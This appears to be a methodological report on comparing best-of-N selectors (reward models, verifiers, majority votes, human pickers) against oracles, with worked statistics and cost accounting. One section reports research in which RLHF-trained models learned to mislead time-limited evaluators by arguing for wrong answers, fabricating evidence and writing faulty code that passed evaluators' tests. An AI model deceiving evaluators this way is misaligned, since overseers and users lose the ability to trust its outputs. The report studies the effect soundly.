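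Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired labellers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. Labellers can misjudge what the researchers would prefer, so a reward model could in principle predict the researchers' judgement better than the labellers did. But the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so their judgement was not a single standard.

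A reward model can pick better than people when an answer's correctness isn't a matter of opinion and people can't reliably check it. They may lack the expertise or the time, or the outputs may be too long. For example, 64 solutions of 5,000 tokens each contain roughly 240,000 words, which would take about 16 hours to read at 250 words per minute. A person with ten minutes would have to skim them, which gives an advantage to a selector that processes every solution in full.

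### Wrong answers that convince people

Time limits hurt people's judgments more when a model has learned to write convincing answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two language models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Evaluators judged each model's output from before and after reinforcement learning, with three minutes for an answer and ten minutes for a program.

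For the questions, the researchers trained the model with either a reward model based on human judgements of similar answers or one based on general chat preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Result (before → after training) | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
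|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the outputs more often, although hardly more of the outputs were correct. With the task-specific reward, they made more errors than random guessing would have produced. They were still careful, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

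Wen and colleagues had people judge single outputs, but a rough calculation shows how approving more wrong programs after training could affect selection. Suppose 30% of the programs in a large pool are correct, and a person approves 80% of the correct ones, then picks at random from everything they approved. About 54% of the picks would be correct at the approval rate for wrong programs from before training, and 42% at the rate from after. The person still beats a random pick in this example, but a selector that checks programs more thoroughly could easily do better.

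The programming results also show that agreement with people can be a poor measure of correctness. People's judgements correlated at 0.59 with the two-test reward, close to the correlation between two people (0.63), but at only 0.49 with true correctness. A selector that imitated these evaluators would therefore agree with them more closely than one that was always right.

The effect may depend on the time limits and the evaluators' expertise, neither of which the experiment varied. More time can make a large difference, since the answer key for the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But the later execution study suggests that expertise and a looser schedule are not always enough, because its proposal reviewers had a week and spent about half an hour on each review, yet their scores predicted the results poorly. That study did not test whether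 training on human feedback contributed to the poor predictions.

### Reading a result against human selection

A reward model may score below a human selector because the people who supplied the evaluation labels share the selector's weakness for convincing answers. The model would then lose points for correctly rejecting a persuasive wrong answer. The usual explanation, that the model ranks the candidates less well, could therefore be mistaken. Scoring both against an answer key, hidden tests or the results of carrying out an idea would show whether the person selects better.

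Interpreting a tie also requires the random baseline. If both selectors score about the same as a random pick, the candidates may be equally good or both selectors may be poor. If both score well above it, they may still be choosing different candidates, as the person and the model did for most of the research ideas. Labels on the prompts where they differ would show whether each has strengths the other lacks. If so, combining them might work better than using either alone.

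If a reward model beats human selection on approval by hurried evaluators, it may only have learned what convinces them. For checkable tasks, the comparison is decided by correctness, using labels from a source that neither the selectors nor the evaluators can influence. For proofs, these labels could come from several experts who did not make the selection and have enough time to check each step.

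If the goal is to match a person's own preference, that person can carefully read the reward model's pick and their own earlier, hurried one, without knowing which is which, and then choose between them. If they choose the reward model's pick, the model has done better than their hurried choice, but not better than their considered preference, which is still the standard.

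## How do the number of candidates, chance and cost affect the verdict?

A verifier can beat a majority vote with four candidates and lose to it with eight. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case on GSM-Plus, a set of 1,319 maths word problems. One small language model wrote eight solutions to each problem. Another judged them in two ways, as a critic that scored each solution separately and as a comparator that chose between two at a time.

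| Candidates | Random pick | Majority vote | Critic | Comparator | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.1% | 49.1% | – | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 49.1% | 49.6% | 57.0% | 60.2% | 63.6% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 59.7% | 61.2% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 49.1% | 66.9% | 62.8% | 75.5% | 83.6% |

Two candidates can only agree or tie, so a vote between them does about as well as a random pick. Voting improves once there are enough candidates for one answer to get more votes than the others. The critic improved much less because it often gave several solutions the same top score. With eight candidates, this happened on 93% of the problems. The comparator recovered between 77% and 80% of the headroom at every pool size above one.

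### What more candidates can do

A random pick has the same expected score at any N, because drawing more candidates does not change their average quality. The vote's score levels off once the vote has settled on the generator's most common answer. The oracle's expected score never falls as N grows. It is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the prompts, where p is the generator's success rate on each prompt. Prompts with p = 0 contribute nothing at any N, so the oracle's score approaches the share of prompts that the generator can solve at all. Suppose a generator has a 50% success rate on 80% of the prompts and never solves the rest. The oracle's expected score is then 40% with one candidate, 75% with four, 79.7% with eight and 80.0% with 16.

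Sunkaraneni and colleagues found a similar plateau on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 nano made eight attempts at each of the 500 issues, and 68.4% of the attempts passed the hidden tests. The oracle reached 79.0% with eight attempts and 79.2% with 16, a difference of one issue. The generator may still be able to solve some of the remaining issues, since 16 attempts would probably all fail on an issue that it solves once in a thousand attempts.

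The full selector, which combined critics and a comparator, solved 76.4% of the issues. Of the 118 it missed, 105 had no passing patch among the eight, so even perfect selection would have solved only 13 more. The paper's recovery rate of 78.3% uses a baseline of 67.0%, which GPT-5.4 nano scored in a separate run with one attempt per issue. If the baseline is instead the average pass rate of the pools, the recovery rate is 75.5%.

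### Drawing the curve from one pool

Researchers can draw these curves without sampling new candidates for every N. From one pool of M labelled candidates, they can calculate what each selector would have scored on average over all the smaller pools of size N drawn from it. If *c* of the M candidates are right, the oracle's expected score is

1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For best-of-N, the researcher sorts the candidates by reward score. The candidate in place *r* wins if the smaller pool includes it and none of those above it, which has a probability of C(M − r, N − 1) / C(M, N). Adding up this probability for the right candidates gives the expected accuracy. For a vote, it is easiest to average over many random draws.

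The pool of five solutions from the start of the report gives these curves:

| N | Random pick | Majority vote | Reward model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

There is only one way to draw five candidates from five, so the last row depends on a single pool. The original pool should therefore be several times larger than the largest N in the results. The points on a curve also share candidates, so the curve can be noisy even if it looks smooth.

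The method assumes that the order of the candidates carries no information, which is worth checking. In another of Sunkaraneni and colleagues' pools, made up of attempts by Gemma-4-31B, the first attempt succeeded on 61.8% of the issues, while the average attempt succeeded on 56.0%. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap if the model had made all eight attempts in the same way. The paper's selection rule breaks remaining ties in favour of the earlier attempt, so a selector that rated every patch equally would have scored 61.8% on this pool, 5.8 points above a random pick. The actual comparator scored 61.0%. Breaking ties at random avoids this problem.

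### Why the score can peak and then fall

Sometimes the reward model's picks get worse as N grows, even though the pools contain more good candidates. This is usually called overoptimisation, after *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied selection and training against a learned reward. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, so as N grows, the winners come from a narrower range of top scores. If wrong answers are common in that range, a larger N makes a wrong pick more likely.

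Suppose that half of a generator's answers to a prompt are right. Reward model A gives its top score to 2% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, perhaps because those wrong answers sound unusually confident. It gives a middle score to 78% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and a low score to the rest. Reward model B has only two scores, pass and fail, and passes 72.4% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. With ties broken at random, both models rank a right answer above a wrong one 76.2% of the time.

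| N | Random pick | Reward model A | Reward model B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 63% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 69% | 74% | 94% |
| 8 | 50% | 60% | 78% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 50% | 43% | 78% | 100% |
| 64 | 50% | 18% | 78% | 100% |

With four candidates, only 22% of the pools contain an answer with model A's top score, so the selected answer usually has the middle score, which is a good sign that it is correct. With 16 candidates, 63% of the pools contain a top-scoring answer, and five out of six top-scoring answers are wrong. A benchmark of answer pairs would rate the two reward models as equally good.

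Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how the result depends on a verifier's error rates. Their tool is the ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, for every possible threshold. Its slope at the start, *s*, measures how many times likelier a right answer is than a wrong one to get the very highest scores. For a prompt with success rate p, best-of-N accuracy approaches this limit as N grows:

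s × p / (s × p + 1 − p)

For model A, *s* is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2 and the limit is 17%. For model B, *s* is 3.62 and the limit is 78%. On a harder prompt, where only 10% of answers are right, the same error rates would give model B a limit of 29%. Accuracy approaches 100% only if the ratio of wrong to right answers approaches zero at the top of the scale.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that, with right-or-wrong labels, accuracy can fall as N grows only if the ROC curve is not concave. This means that some higher range of scores contains fewer right answers for each wrong one than a lower range does. Model A meets this condition, since it gives its top score to right answers a fifth as often as to wrong ones, and its middle score 7.8 times as often. The proof applies to the ROC curve for a single prompt. A curve that combines many prompts can be concave because the verifier scores easy prompts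 higher, so it can't rule out a fall on individual prompts.

### Small pools do not predict large ones

The gain from one candidate to two depends only on the success rate and on A, the accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong answer:

gain = p × (1 − p) × (2A − 1)

Both reward models in the example therefore gain 13.1 points with two candidates. With more candidates, one keeps improving while the other falls below a random pick. Dorner and colleagues prove that results at small N generally cannot determine results at large N, because the two depend on different parts of the ROC curve.

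In experiments on one GSM8K question with 1,000 sampled answers, several verifiers had almost identical scores with up to three candidates and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed similarly with few candidates, but a clear gap appeared with more. A test with four candidates is therefore a poor guide to which verifier a developer should use with 64.

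### Ten attempts and no improvement

*SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that some judges made little or no use of extra candidates. Each candidate was a trajectory, the complete record of an AI agent's work on a task in an area such as finance or software engineering. Each judge marked trajectories as passes or failures, and the selector chose one of the passes at random. All the judges saw the same draws of one to ten trajectories from stored pools for 14 tasks. A single trajectory succeeded 22.9% of the time.

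The table shows how each judge performed on all 203 trajectories and how often the trajectory it picked from ten succeeded. The "agent" judges are Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools for inspecting files, and the refined one also has written instructions for checking the work.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Success with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 51% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 68% | 28.6% |
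| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 79% | 29.5% |
| Agent, no instructions | 81% | 67% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with rubrics | 66% | 60% | 38.4% |
| Agent, refined instructions | 72% | 46% | 45.5% |

GPT-5.2 accepted failures slightly more often than successes, so nine extra trajectories unsurprisingly did not help. The error rates do not fully explain the order of the other judges. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made better picks with rubrics than without them, even though it separated successes from failures less well over the whole set. Selection depends on the errors within each task, which rates over the whole set can hide.

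The agent without instructions did best with five trajectories and then declined, as did a majority vote of three judges. These declines could be noise, because there were only 14 tasks and each is worth 7.1 points. The refined agent's lead over the judge with rubrics is also 7.1 points, or one task. Han and colleagues averaged over eight draws per task, but more draws from the same tasks don't measure how the judges would do on other tasks. The draws also overlap heavily because each task has only about 15 trajectories.

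### When the oracle rises by luck

Luck in the outcomes can inflate the oracle's score, just as rating errors do. For example, the same robot movement may lead to success on one attempt and failure on the next, depending on what happens afterwards.

Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, using a robot-control model in simulated kitchen tasks. They repeatedly restored the simulation to the same moment and tried 16 candidate movements, letting the model continue from each one. When they picked the best outcome from single trials, the gain over the average candidate appeared to be 10.2 points. When they chose the movement that did best in three trials and scored it on a fourth, the gain was 0.9 points. The first gain kept growing with the number of candidates, while the second stayed close to zero.

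This problem does not arise for a finished answer to a maths question, because its correct label is fixed. It can arise for software agents if the tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, or if a candidate is a plan that the agent still has to carry out. Running each candidate again before computing the oracle shows how much of the headroom is real.

### Is the lead larger than chance?

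A reward model and a vote on the same pools can be compared in the same way as a reward model and a length rule, using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where their results differ. Suppose that, out of 500 prompts, only the reward model is right on 35 and only the vote is right on 25. The reward model leads by ten prompts, or 2 points. If the two were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven among these 60 prompts (the p-value) would be 0.20 by the usual approximation and 0.25 by exact calculation. This result therefore gives no good reason to believe that the reward model is better.

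A confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. The standard error of the lead is about √60 / 500, or 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from −1 to 5 points, which means the reward model could be slightly worse than the vote or considerably better. If both selectors score about 70% and a researcher ignores the pairing, the standard error rises to 2.9 points and the interval is almost twice as wide. Even with pairing, if the selectors disagreed this often, the interval around a 2-point lead would exclude zero only with about 1,150 prompts or more, and an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size would require about 2,300.

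McNemar's test requires right-or-wrong labels and independent cases. The bootstrap, which resamples the prompts, is more general. The researcher draws 500 prompts with replacement from the original 500, so some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates every result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each result form its 95% confidence interval. Each prompt must keep its whole pool of candidates and every selector's choice, which preserves the pairing. Resampling individual candidates would be a mistake, because 16 answers to one prompt contain much less information about other prompts than answers to 16 different prompts.

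The bootstrap also works for the recovery rate, where all three scores are uncertain. On GSM-Plus with eight candidates, Sunkaraneni and colleagues' comparator had a recovery rate of 76.7%, with an interval from 72.7% to 80.7%. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. If a reward model was trained only once, another training run could give a different result, and measuring that variation requires training the model again.

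Related prompts should also be resampled together. Han and colleagues used McNemar's test on 203 trajectories and found that the refined instructions raised the agent's accuracy by 14.8 points, with a p-value below 0.0001. Those trajectories came from only 14 tasks, so resampling by task would probably give a weaker result. In *Reward Engine*, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) resampled whole scenarios for one of their benchmarks, Claw-Eval, because its 104 tasks are based on 68 scenarios, many of which appear in two languages.

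The Reward Engine study also shows how much the conclusion can depend on the baseline. For each task, Reward Engine writes a set of checks, tests them on deliberately flawed examples and freezes them. An agent then produces three candidates: one from the task alone, one revised using the checks, and one guided by separate suggestions. A panel of language models uses the check results to choose among them.

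| Average score (0–100) | WorkBuddy Bench Office (50 tasks) | Claw-Eval (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 80.38 | 89.11 |
| Always the revised candidate | 81.10 | 90.97 |
| Selected candidate | 82.21 | 91.47 |
| Oracle | 87.50 | 95.10 |

On the office tasks, selection beat a random candidate by 1.83 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 3.61. Its lead over the agent's ordinary output was 1.16 points, with an interval from −1.60 to 3.96. Selection beat the simple rule of always taking the revised candidate, which requires no panel, by only 1.11 points. On Claw-Eval, the same rule captured about four-fifths of the gain over a random candidate. Most of the gain on Claw-Eval therefore did not require choosing among the candidates, although the checks had already helped to produce the revision.

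### Same pools, same information, same tuning

The pairing only works if every selector chooses from the same candidates, so researchers should save the pools before any selector runs. Vaidya and colleagues did this in their causal-reasoning study and also fixed the tie rules in advance. Their software removed the correct answers and all marks from the files before scoring, then restored them after each selector had chosen. This protects against accidents as well as cheating, since a file name or stray field that reveals the label may affect a language model judge's choice.

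Selectors should also have the same information, unless the study is testing the effect of that information. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave a comparator access to the project's code as well as the patches, the share of issues it solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, with the same set of patches by Qwen3.6-27B. If only one of two verifiers had access to the code, a gap of this size would be weak evidence of which was the better judge.

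Tuning can matter even more. Han and colleagues' agent scored 33.9% with ten trajectories and no instructions, 30.4% with the first version of the instructions, and 45.5% after an automated process revised the instructions using mistakes on separate development cases. Other judges might also have improved with similar tuning, so a tuned verifier should be compared with tuned baselines. Tuning a length rule could mean choosing a target length on the development prompts, and tuning a vote could mean improving how the software recognises equivalent answers.

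Choosing a selector's settings on the test prompts gives it an advantage. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report 76.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the highest score among the six critic thresholds they list for that pool. The effect is small here, because the lowest of the six is 75.8%. Reporting each selector at the N where it did best creates the same problem, and the effect could be larger because a noisy curve has more peaks to choose from.

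### What else the same money could buy

Running a verifier uses compute that could have generated more candidates. If scoring a candidate takes a quarter as much compute as generating one, generating and scoring 16 candidates takes as much compute as generating 20, so the verifier's choice among 16 should be compared with a vote over 20. In general, if generating a candidate takes *g* units of compute and scoring it takes *v*, a verifier's choice among N candidates should be compared with a vote over N × (1 + v / g).

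On GSM-Plus, this adjustment would be very large. For each problem, the generator used about 3,600 tokens to produce eight solutions, and the judge used about 217,000 tokens to evaluate them. The two models are similar in size, so the generator could have written about 490 solutions with the same total computation. The comparator led the vote by 8.6 points when both used eight solutions. A vote over 490 might score much higher than 66.9%, since the vote was still improving between four and eight solutions, or it might level off soon after eight.

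On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, where attempts are long and patches are short, judging was a better use of money than more attempts. Sunkaraneni and colleagues put the cost of eight attempts at about $0.90 per issue. Comparing every pair of patches once cost another $0.07 and raised the success rate from 68.4% for a random pick to 75.5%. Eight more attempts would have cost another $0.90, and even perfect selection would have gained only 0.2 points from them. More judging soon stopped helping too. Three comparisons per pair gave 76.2% for about $0.20, while 15 gave 75.9% for $0.96.

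An exact check can make a learned verifier unnecessary. On 598 block-stacking puzzles, a learned selector and a simple program that checks the plan both reached 99.0%. The learned selector used 114 million tokens in total, while generating the five candidates per puzzle that the program checked used 18 million. Stopping at the first plan that passed would have cut the 18 million to 6 million.

Stopping early can also save computation with an imperfect verifier. In rejection sampling, the generator produces one answer at a time and the verifier accepts the first that scores above a threshold. Reward model B from the earlier example passes 46% of all answers, so it would need 2.2 answers on average to accept one, and 78% of the accepted answers would be right. Best-of-N needs about eight answers to reach that accuracy. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any prompt with a concave ROC curve,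 rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. However, generating answers one after another is slower than generating them all at once.

### The table a study should report

The table below shows the minimum that a selection experiment should report, using invented numbers for a study with 500 prompts and one generator. Generating a candidate counts as one unit of cost, and scoring it counts as a quarter of a unit. The fifth column gives the reward model's lead with 16 candidates and the 95% interval for that lead.

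| Selector | Score, N = 4 | Score, N = 16 | Recovery rate, N = 16 | Reward model's lead | Cost, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 12.0 (9.4 to 14.6) | 1 |
| Shortest response | 63.4% | 65.0% | 21% | 7.0 (2.7 to 11.3) | 16 |
| Majority vote | 66.0% | 70.0% | 42% | 2.0 (−1.0 to 5.0) | 16 |
| Majority vote, equal cost | 67.2% | 70.4% | 43% | 1.6 (−1.4 to 4.6) | 20 |
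| Reward model | 69.0% | 72.0% | 50% | – | 20 |
| Oracle | 76.4% | 84.0% | 100% | – | – |

The equal-cost vote uses five candidates in the N = 4 column and 20 in the other column. Its recovery rate is measured against the pools of 16, so that all the rates have the same scale.

Other studies will need different rows. If the pools mix several generators, the table needs a row for always choosing from the best generator. For code, it needs a row for a selector that runs the available tests. If a language model can solve the problems itself, the table needs a row for the accuracy of its own answers. Open-ended tasks have no vote, but they may have a human selector, and other people should label that person's picks.

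The text beside the table should give the size of the original pools, the source of the labels, the tie rule, the prompts used for tuning, and the number of prompts with both right and wrong candidates. In the invented study, the reward model clearly beats a random pick and the length rule, but 500 prompts are too few to tell whether it beats the vote.
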